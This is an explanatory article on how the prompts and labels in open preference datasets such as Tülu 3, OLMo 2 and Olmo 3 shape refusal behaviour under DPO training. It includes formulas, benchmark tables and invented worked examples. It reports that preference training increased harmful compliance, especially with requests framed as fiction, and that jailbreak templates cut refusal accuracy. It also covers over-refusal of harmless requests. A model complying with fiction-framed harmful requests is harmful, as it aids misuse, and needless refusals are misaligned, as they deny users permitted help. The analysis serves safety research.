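# How the prompts in open preference datasets shape safety training

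## Preference data and safety training: the basics

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses, one marked as better than the other. Developers train language models on these datasets so that the models answer more like the better responses and less like the worse ones. Most of the prompts ask for harmless things such as a proof or a recipe. Others ask for help with a crime, or only sound as if they do, so the choice of prompts affects which requests the trained model carries out and which it refuses. Many of these datasets are open, meaning anyone can download them, read the pairs and repeat the training.

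### The order of training

A language model goes through several stages of training, each starting from the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that the previous stage produced. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

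Post-training covers all the training that turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of better and worse responses. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer might earn a reward, for example, when a program confirms that its code works or its sum is correct. Post-training takes much less time than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the family, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of pretraining and about nine of post-training.

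The order of training stages varies somewhat between developers and has changed over time. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) described the usual procedure as SFT, then training a separate reward model on human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), merged the last two phases into one. Ai2's later recipes keep DPO and add reinforcement learning with checkable answers after it. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that follows models from stage to stage, lists the stages of one open model, Apertus 1.5, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. It also covers a line of Olmo 3 that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. To attribute a change in behaviour to preference data, researchers therefore need the checkpoints (saved copies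 of the model) from immediately before and after the preference stage.

### A preference pair

The following pair is an invented example and comes from no dataset.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My Python script has frozen. How do I kill it? |
| Chosen response | Press Ctrl+C in the terminal where the script is running. If nothing happens, open a second terminal, look up the script's process number with `pgrep -f` and the file name, and run `kill` followed by that number. |
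| Rejected response | I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing. If you are thinking of hurting someone, please talk to a person you trust. |

Training on this pair makes the helpful answer more likely relative to the refusal. Developers count on the effect spreading to similar prompts, since no dataset can contain every question that uses the word "kill". If someone swapped the two labels, training on the same prompt and responses would push the model towards refusing. The label may come from a person, a second language model acting as a judge, or a fixed rule.

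### Prompts, responses and labels

The prompt distribution of a dataset is the share of training examples that each kind of prompt makes up. The share and the number of examples can move in opposite directions, as they do in the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which gives direct answers without a written-out chain of reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues list about 2.15 million prompts for its SFT stage and 259,922 for its preference stage, which draws on Dolci, the open post-training data of Olmo 3. Three of the sources count as safety sources. They supply 110,295 prompts to SFT, about 5% of the total, and only 26,671 to preference training, about 10% of the total. The developers also treated the preference mix as a ratio within a fixed data budget when they tuned it.

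The prompts in a dataset can be sorted by source or by task. The 10% is a share of sources, not of harmful requests. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) sorted open preference datasets by task, using a language model to assign each prompt to one of twelve categories. Requests for information were the largest category in all four of the general datasets they compared, making up between 37% and 51% of the examples. Neither way of sorting gives the proportion of prompts that a model ought to refuse.

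Even a carefully balanced set of prompts doesn't determine what a model will learn from a preference dataset. The responses depend on the models that wrote them, so two teams could collect answers to identical prompts from different models and end up with datasets that push a model in different directions. Labels are another source of variation. Djuhera and colleagues ran a separate reward model over five open datasets and found that in four of them it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement must come from the reward model's own errors or preferences, so it can't be read as the error rate of the labels.

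### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The DPO loss grew out of an older objective, in which a model should earn as much reward as possible while paying a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that problem. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

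In words: take the probability that the reference model gives to a response, scale it up or down according to the reward $r$, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, holds that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains no reward model at all. It needs only one log-ratio for each response,

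$$m(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the loss compares the two log-ratios in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,m(y_c)-\beta\,m(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to a whole response. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model taken right after SFT. The fraction inside $m$ therefore measures how much training has changed a response's probability, and is above 1 if the response has become more likely and below 1 if it has become less likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ with $\mathcal{D}$ beneath it means an average over all the pairs in the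 dataset, and the prompt distribution enters the formula through this average.

A made-up example shows the effect of β. At the first step the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15. With β at 0.1, the bracket holds 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss drops to about 0.13, which leaves little to gain from further training on that pair. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a β of 0.01 in its experiments. At that value, the same changes leave the loss at about 0.60, and training keeps widening the gap between the two responses. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model before the training signal fades.

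Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the model close to the reference model in the older procedure: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and an unrestrained model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. DPO needs no separate penalty because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference model already builds this restraint into the loss. The restraint is soft, and it applies to the model's behaviour in general, without specifically protecting refusals learned in SFT.

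Two features of the formula matter for safety. First, it treats a pair about weapons the same way as a pair about algebra, because it uses only the probabilities of their responses. Second, it depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, so the loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one loses probability faster. Practical recipes also adjust the formula. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes an Ai2 recipe that started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models, divides each log-ratio by the length of its response to counter the tendency of judges and people to prefer long answers.

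### How developers measure safety

A model can fail in two opposite ways. Harmful compliance means carrying out a request that the developers want the model to refuse. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, like the question about the frozen script. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that only measures harmful compliance.

The XSTest benchmark contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar alarming words. A model that refused every prompt would handle 44% of them correctly, and one that answered every prompt would handle 56% correctly. Other benchmarks contain only harmful requests, written either plainly or inside a jailbreak, which is text wrapped around a request to get past a model's refusals.

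Researchers often report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a judge counts as answered harmfully, so lower is better. Lambert and colleagues instead report accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model refuses or complies as it should, so higher is better. Subtracting one from 100 doesn't always give the other, because a muddled or useless answer to a harmful request is not a refusal, but a strict judge may not count it as harmful either.

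The judge is nearly always another model, because people cannot read thousands of responses after every training run. Lambert and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that labels each response as a refusal or as compliance, so any mistakes it makes affect the scores. The Tülu 3 training prompts also include material from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and two of the six safety benchmarks are the test sets of those projects. Very high scores on these two are probably due in part to training on similar prompts. The following are the accuracies on the six benchmarks before and after preference training, for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

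| Benchmark | What it contains | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful prompts | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts | 90.4 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 plain and adversarial items | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts from 13 kinds of attack | 95.8 | 87.0 | 95.3 | 87.0 |
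| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful prompts in jailbreak templates | 88.3 | 69.7 | 93.7 | 69.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless adversarial prompts | 86.7 | 81.1 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Average | | 93.1 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 89.0 |

The models' average scores fell by five or six points, but the changes varied widely between benchmarks. The models hardly changed on WildGuardTest and improved on XSTest. On Do-Anything-Now, the larger model fell by almost 25 points, which accounts for about three quarters of its net decline. XSTest can also hide changes because its single score combines safe and unsafe prompts, so fewer needless refusals could mask some new harmful compliance.

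A model's safety average can stay nearly flat while the model becomes more willing to comply with some kinds of harmful requests. Ettinger and colleagues give the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model a safety average of 89.5 after SFT and 89.9 after DPO. Yet Ai2 (2026), in an account of work by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, including requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction or as a hypothetical. The account does not give the model's size, so its finding cannot be compared directly with the 7B average, but both results could be true. For example, if fictional framings made up 5% of a harmful test set and compliance on them rose from 10% to 70%, overall compliance would rise by three percentage points.

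*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similarly narrow change in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests when a distractor was present. No simple feature of the wording identifies this pattern.

### Why the evidence comes from open data

Most developers of leading models do not publish their preference pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues note. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues checked the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and found that none of the developers had released their post-training data. Outsiders can measure a closed model's refusals, but they cannot see which preference pairs it was trained on or rule out that the test prompts were in its training data.

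Open releases remove both obstacles. Ai2 publishes the pairs, the training code and a checkpoint after each stage, so a researcher can delete or edit some pairs, rerun the preference stage and compare the result with the official model. Ai2 says this access allowed Goodfire to trace part of the increase in harmful compliance to individual examples in Dolci in which the chosen response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. However, much of what the public knows about preference data and refusals comes from a handful of model families, several of which come from one institute and share many prompt sources. Only the largest developers can test whether their closed datasets have the same effects.

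## How an open preference mixture is assembled

The preference data for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 grew out of the UltraFeedback dataset. Earlier preference datasets mostly relied on people to compare answers, and were small or covered only a few kinds of task. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected answers from many different models and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge them. Tülu 3 kept UltraFeedback's sequence of steps: gather prompts, get several answers to each, have a judge model score the answers, and use the scores to form preference pairs.

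### UltraFeedback

The 63,967 prompts came from six public collections. ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations that users had posted online, supplied 20,000. Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, two sets of machine-written instructions, supplied 10,000 each. The rest came from FLAN, a compilation of older language-processing tasks, and from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, whose questions are designed to elicit false statements from a model. Cui and colleagues picked these collections to exercise instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness, and honesty about uncertainty, but not the refusal of harmful requests.

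The answers came from a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. The team picked four models at random for each prompt. The pool included several sizes of the same model, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, whose answers tend to share a style but differ in quality. A model trained on the data is therefore less likely to learn to treat style as a sign of quality. The team also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, which added variety.

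GPT-4 then read each prompt with all four answers. It scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the four abilities, following written criteria, and explained its scores. Four answers make six pairs per prompt, or 383,802 pairs across the dataset. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because two answers with equal scores give no preference.

To check the scores against human judgment, the team trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone. Its choices matched people's in an average of 66.8% of comparisons across four human-labelled datasets, where guessing would give 50%. In a reward model that also used other open data, the team tried replacing the separate scores with a single overall score. Accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.0% on one of the four datasets and changed by a point or less on the others. However, GPT-4 had given the overall scores to one answer at a time, so the drop could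 come from losing the side-by-side comparison.

### One prompt's path into Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues rebuilt this procedure with newer models and many more prompts. For example, suppose that WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, includes this invented prompt: "Write a scene in which a locksmith teaches her apprentice to open a locked car."

Prompts first have to pass several filters. The Tülu 3 team checked the licence of every collection and excluded ShareGPT because its users had not agreed to have models trained on their conversations. They also removed empty messages, messages with keywords such as "OpenAI", and prompts that overlapped with test sets. UltraFeedback shrank from 63,967 prompts to 41,635, mostly because its ShareGPT prompts were removed. Excluding ShareGPT for legal reasons also changed the prompt distribution, because WildChat replaced it as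 the main source of real users' requests.

Other prompts are synthetic. The team took about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked GPT-4o to write a task from each person's point of view. This produced maths problems, programming exercises and instructions with checkable constraints, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

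Next, four models chosen at random from a pool of open and proprietary models answer the prompt. For some prompts, one of the answers comes from Tülu's own SFT model. Researchers call such an answer on-policy because the model in training, or a close earlier version of it, wrote it. The choice of answers matters even when the prompts stay the same. When Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts of three existing datasets but regenerated the answers and labels, the resulting models scored better than those trained on the original pairs.

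GPT-4o then scores each answer from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects that UltraFeedback used, and the team averages the four scores. For the locksmith prompt, the invented scores might look like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scene with a working method | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| A scene that stays vague about the method | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
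| A list of tools and no scene | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |
| A refusal | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |

The answer with the highest mean becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is picked at random from the answers with a lower mean, so each of the other three has a one-in-three chance. If the refusal is picked, training pushes the model away from refusing requests like this one. If the list is picked, training mostly teaches the model to write the scene the user asked for.

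The same rule applies to requests that a model should refuse. The four aspects do not include harmlessness, so a refusal is chosen only if GPT-4o scores it well on those four. If all four models comply with a dangerous request, the chosen response must be one that complies.

The chosen response is only the best of four, and it can still be bad. Lambert and colleagues generated more than 66,000 extra pairs from prompts to which they had added checkable constraints, then ran a program to test whether each chosen response met them. Only about 26,000 pairs, or roughly 40%, passed. Adding these pairs to the mix raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark of such constraints, by just one point and slightly lowered the overall average. The final mix therefore contains pairs that had not been checked this way.

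A smaller set, Persona IF, needs no judge. Its chosen responses come from the SFT data, and each answers a prompt with several constraints. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt to loosen one constraint, and the answer to the rewritten prompt becomes the rejected response. The label is much easier to trust because the rejected response breaks a known constraint of the original prompt.

The choice of judge made little difference in the team's tests. They had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' overall averages ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B's labels to 57.3 with GPT-4o's, and their safety averages ranged from 61.6 to 62.8. But UltraFeedback's prompts were picked for abilities other than safety, so the five judges could still disagree sharply about harmful requests. Judging is also expensive. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*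 (2025), which proposes a cheaper way to make pairs, puts the cost of GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 at about $10,000, or just under four cents a prompt.

### The SFT mixture and the preference mixture

Tülu 3 uses quite different mixtures for SFT and preference training. The SFT mixture contains 939,344 prompts. Maths makes up 36%, code 15%, general conversation 12% and safety 12%. Knowledge tasks and multilingual prompts make up about 11% each, and instructions with precise constraints only 3%.

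The 110,983 safety prompts in the SFT mixture come from three collections:

- CoCoNot (10,983 prompts) covers requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. Some are unsafe, while others are incomplete, have no determinable answer or treat the model as a human being. It also includes contrasting prompts that the model should answer, which help to prevent over-refusal.
- WildJailbreak (50,000 prompts) contains plain and adversarial requests, both harmful and harmless.
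- WildGuardMix (50,000 prompts) has a similar range. Its original answers came from weaker models, so the team had GPT-4o write new ones.

The preference mixture has a different balance, and it also varies with the size of the model:

| Part of the preference mixture | Pairs | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused SFT prompts, answers from other models | 96,911 | yes | yes |
| Reused SFT prompts, one on-policy answer | 19,444 | yes | yes |
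| Older Tülu 2 prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts already used in SFT | 17,207 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | 82,783 | no | yes |
| UltraFeedback prompts after filtering | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| Persona IF | 19,890 | yes | no |
| Total | | 271,409 | 334,302 |

Prompts with precise constraints make up 3% of the SFT mixture and 35% of the 8B preference mixture. WildChat supplies about a third of the pairs in the 70B preference mixture.

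This breakdown has no separate row for safety, so the three safety collections can only enter through the reused SFT prompts. Lambert and colleagues don't say how many of those are safety prompts. Their overview of all prompt sources lists 63,695 safety prompts for preference training, but its entries add up to 425,145, while the two mixtures together contain only 354,192 different pairs. Dividing 63,695 by the size of either mixture would therefore give a misleading share.

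### How the developers set the proportions

The Tülu 3 team chose the proportions by training models, mostly at the 8B size, on many candidate mixtures and comparing their average scores. Preference pairs for maths and code written from personas did not improve maths or code and slightly lowered the average, so the team dropped them. They kept Persona IF because it clearly improved IFEval, although it slightly lowered the 8B model's scores elsewhere. The combination that matches the final mixture averaged 61.99, compared with 62.27 for the same combination without Persona IF. That gap is about as large as the differences between repeated SFT runs of the 8B model with different random seeds.

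One candidate mixture included CoCoNot as a separate preference set and averaged 61.17. It also differed from the final mixture in other ingredients, so CoCoNot's effect on the average is unclear.

The average used to choose a mixture gives equal weight to 12 scores, and safety is only one of them, so a 12-point fall in safety lowers the average by one point. The 8B model lost 5.9 safety points in preference training, which took about half a point off the average. Over the same stage, its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to general requests, rose by 21.1 points and added almost 1.8 points to the average. Overall, the average rose from 60.6 to 64.7. A team that picks mixtures this way will readily accept some loss of safety unless it also sets a minimum safety score.

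### From Tülu 3 to OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

OLMo 2 stays close to this recipe. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the model family, describes the same three stages of post-training, with more attention to permissive licences. For SFT, the developers made one version of the mixture for the 7B and 13B models and a slightly modified one for the 1B and 32B models. They also tried leaving out the multilingual data, because OLMo 2 isn't trained for multilingual tasks.

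The preference data for OLMo 2 also differs by model size. The developers sampled on-policy answers from early SFT versions of the 7B and 13B models and built an independent dataset for each, so a bad pair in the 7B set may be missing from the 13B set.

Olmo 3 changes how the pairs are made. The Tülu 3 recipe relies on models stronger than the one being trained, both to write good answers and to judge them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes a simpler method in which one small model writes every chosen response and an even smaller model writes every rejected one. It needs no judge, because the larger model's answer is usually better and the training depends only on the difference in quality. Ettinger and colleagues extended this method for Dolci Instruct DPO, the preference data for the Instruct models. They added multi-turn conversations and adjusted response lengths to encourage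 short answers. The Olmo 3 models that reason before answering have their own preference sets, called Dolci Think DPO.

| | Tülu 3 | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT data | 939,344 prompts | Two versions of an adapted Tülu 3 mixture | About 2.15 million prompts |
| Preference data | 271,409 pairs for 8B and 334,302 for 70B | Independent sets for 7B and 13B | 259,922 prompts |
| Who writes the answers | Four models from a large pool, or the SFT model and another model | Tülu 3 approach, with on-policy answers from early OLMo 2 models | A larger and a smaller model in the basic method, plus multi-turn data |
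| What decides the label | GPT-4o's mean score, with a random lower-scoring answer as rejected | Tülu 3 approach | In the basic method, which model wrote the answer |

The basic Delta Learning method always labels the larger model's answer as the preferred one, whatever the answers say. A pair therefore teaches refusal if only the larger model refuses a harmful request, and compliance if only the smaller one does. A mixture built this way will therefore pass on the larger model's habits with harmful requests wherever the smaller model behaves differently.

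The number of safety prompts for SFT fell by fewer than 700 between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct, so the developers probably reused the same collections with a little more filtering. The whole SFT mixture more than doubled, so safety prompts fell from about 12% of it to 5%.

### Five open datasets compared

Djuhera and colleagues examined five preference datasets pair by pair, including Tülu 3's. They call the 8B version of the Tülu 3 data TuluDPO and count 272,898 pairs in it, slightly more than the number in the Tülu 3 report.

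| Dataset | Size | Basis of the labels | Requests for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mostly GPT-4o scores | 38% |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 scores | 49% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Bugs inserted into working code | None (all code) |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | Labels from several older datasets, with a minimum score for chosen responses | 37% |
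| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Scores from human annotators | 51% |

Maths was the second most common category overall, making up 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2–6% of the general datasets. These shares are rough. A second table in the same study conflicts with them, listing information requests at 48.6% of TuluDPO and maths at 5.3%.

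Llama 3.3 70B, the model that sorted the prompts by task, also rated their difficulty and quality. It rated more than three quarters of the prompts in four of the datasets as good or excellent. In HelpSteer2, it rated 35% as average or worse, often because the user had left out some context. The study's reward model tended to give higher scores to the chosen responses for prompts of higher quality.

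The reward model agreed with the labels more often on Code-Preference-Pairs than on the four general datasets, where it agreed 70–80% of the time. An inserted bug gives a clear reason to prefer one response, as does a broken constraint in Persona IF. In the general datasets, the two responses can be almost equally good. Some responses in UltraFeedback have tied scores, so whoever pairs them has to pick a winner arbitrarily.

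Djuhera and colleagues used these ratings and reward scores to build a smaller mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They kept a pair only if its prompt was rated good or excellent, its difficulty was above "very easy", and the reward model preferred the chosen response. The chosen response's reward also had to be above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th percentile for Code-Preference-Pairs, which would otherwise have filled the mixture with code. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained.

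This first version beat TuluDPO only narrowly on the Llama model, averaging 54.16 against 53.96, and did worse on instruction following, code and one of the two maths benchmarks. The quality filters had also changed the mix of tasks, so the team added 17,000 maths and code pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with slightly weaker prompts but high rewards. The final mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, yet it raised the average to 56.04 on the Llama model and from 59.56 to 62.05 on a Qwen model. It also had the best average on six further models. Much of the gain came from the added pairs rather than from quality filtering.

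These results don't show whether UltraMix makes a model safer. Llama 3.3 70B also gave every prompt a safety label, but Djuhera and colleagues treated those labels as "low-impact" and didn't use them to choose pairs. Their 14 benchmarks all test general abilities such as knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following, and none contains harmful requests that a model should refuse. Safety labels could therefore matter a great deal for refusals without affecting these scores.

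The filters might even weaken refusals. If the reward model tends to score a refusal below a detailed answer, UltraMix would lose pairs in which the refusal was the chosen response and keep pairs in which it was the rejected one. Checking this would require counting refusals among the chosen and rejected responses before and after filtering, then testing the trained models on harmful requests.

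## How the mix of prompts enters the training signal

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how strongly each preference pair influences the model's weights, and therefore how much each kind of prompt affects training. A gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

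### From the loss to the gradient

The function σ in the DPO loss takes one number for each pair, the margin:

$$\Delta=\beta\,m(y_c)-\beta\,m(y_r)$$

The margin starts at 0 and grows as training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss on a single pair is −log σ(Δ), and its derivative with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big]=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)=-\sigma(-\Delta)$$

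The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities are constants, and the margin changes only through the probabilities of the model in training. Applying the chain rule and averaging over the dataset gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big],\qquad w=\sigma(-\Delta)$$

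A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The pair weight $w$ scales both pushes. It is 0.5 when training starts and shrinks as the margin grows. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, the margin reached 2, which gives a weight of 0.12. With β at 0.01, the same changes in probability give a weight of 0.45. If training on other pairs lowers this pair's margin to −2, its weight rises to 0.88.

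Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the pair weight. On a Reddit summarisation task, the resulting model produced long runs of the word "when".

The average in the formula runs over all pairs, so it can be split by kind of prompt. If $p_k$ is the share of pairs whose prompts are of kind $k$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}_k\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

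The effect of weapons prompts on training, for example, depends on their share of the data, which responses their labels favour, and how far training has already separated the preferred response from the rejected one in each pair. Each extra copy of a pair counts as another pair.

Adding enough maths problems to double the dataset would halve the share of weapons prompts and their average contribution to each training step. One pass through the data would take twice as many steps, so the total contribution of the weapons pairs would stay about the same. But the maths pairs would also contribute to training, and a team limited to a fixed number of pairs would have to drop others to make room for them.

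The pair weight depends only on how the model has changed since SFT, so a pair starts at 0.5 whether the SFT model nearly always refuses the request or nearly always complies.

### A worked example with fiction prompts

Suppose a dataset has 260,000 pairs, about as many as the preference mix for Olmo 3 Instruct. Of these, 10,400 (4%) contain harmful requests, each with one response that refuses and one that complies. Some of the requests ask for the harmful content as part of a story. The counts are invented, but Dolci does contain real pairs that favour complying with a harmful request.

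| Harmful requests | Refusal chosen | Compliance chosen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed as fiction | 400 | 1,100 | 700 towards compliance |
| All others | 7,400 | 1,500 | 5,900 towards refusal |
| Total | 7,800 | 2,600 | 5,200 towards refusal |

At the first step, every pair has a weight of one half. If the pairs are otherwise equal in effect, the harmful requests contribute 5,200 × ½ = 2,600 units towards refusal, or 0.01 when averaged over the whole dataset. The fiction prompts contribute 350 units towards compliance. Of the pairs with fictional framing, 73% train the model to comply, but a developer who looked only at the totals would see three refusals for every compliant answer and expect a safer model.

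The pair weights then change. As the model becomes more likely to refuse, pairs that favour refusal lose weight and pairs that favour compliance gain it. Suppose that a model treats a whole group of prompts alike, and let $d$ be the margin of the pairs that favour refusal, so that the others have a margin of $-d$. With $N_r$ pairs for refusal and $N_c$ for compliance, the pushes cancel when

$$N_r\,\sigma(-d)=N_c\,\sigma(d),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\log\frac{N_r}{N_c}$$

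For all the harmful requests together, $d$ is log 3, or about 1.1. A model that could not tell the fiction prompts from the rest would settle at that value and refuse both more often than it did after SFT. A model that could distinguish them would settle at about 1.6 on the ordinary requests and −1.0 on the fictional ones, becoming more compliant on the fictional ones than before. The number of fiction prompts affects how quickly this happens, but how their labels divide determines whether the model ends up more or less compliant on them. Developers often train for only one pass through the data, so training may stop before $d$ settles.

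### Response length and overlap between prompts

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a page of instructions usually produces a larger gradient than a one-line refusal. Counting pairs ignores this difference. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length, as the Tülu 3 recipe does, reduces the difference but doesn't remove every effect of length.

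The pairs also affect one another, because all prompts pass through the same model weights. After one small step of plain gradient descent on a pair, the log-probability of some response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by roughly

$$\eta\,\beta\,w\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The dot product is large and positive when both responses depend on the same model weights in similar ways. Refusals of ordinary harmful requests therefore also push the model towards refusing fictional ones, though probably less strongly.

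This overlap could reverse the result for the fiction prompts. Suppose the fiction prompts affect one another at full strength, and each ordinary request affects them at a fixed fraction of that strength. If the fraction is 10%, the ordinary requests contribute a difference of 590 towards refusal, which is less than the fiction prompts' 700 towards compliance. At about 12% the two are equal, and above that the model becomes more likely to refuse fictional requests at the first step. Developers can't determine this fraction from a count of labels, so they can only use the count to identify groups of prompts worth testing.

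### Prompts that the data lacks

Preference training affects requests outside the dataset only through this overlap. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem in which a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the comparisons. The theorem shows that DPO gives such a response no direct support, but it can't be literally true of a model whose responses share weights, because the dot product above is rarely exactly zero.

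#### Real and synthetic prompts

An experiment on general helpfulness shows that the match between training prompts and later prompts matters. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two preference datasets. One used prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the other used synthetic prompts. The same SFT model wrote both sets of responses. For the real prompts, a reward model scored several responses, and the team paired the best one with another chosen at random.

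The same reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won, with 95% confidence intervals over three runs.

| Training prompts | 1,024 unseen LMSYS prompts | 805 AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real (LMSYS) | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |
| Synthetic | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

Real prompts from LMSYS worked better on test prompts from the same collection, while synthetic prompts did slightly better on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval intervals overlap, but synthetic prompts also had a higher average reward, and the intervals for that measure do not overlap. Real prompts therefore have no general advantage and help most when the test prompts resemble them. The SFT stage had also used LMSYS prompts, which may have widened the real prompts' lead on the LMSYS test.

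The study didn't measure refusals. If the pattern carries over to safety, a dataset full of blunt, machine-written harmful requests would protect a model less well against the indirect requests that real users make.

#### Why refusals may not spread

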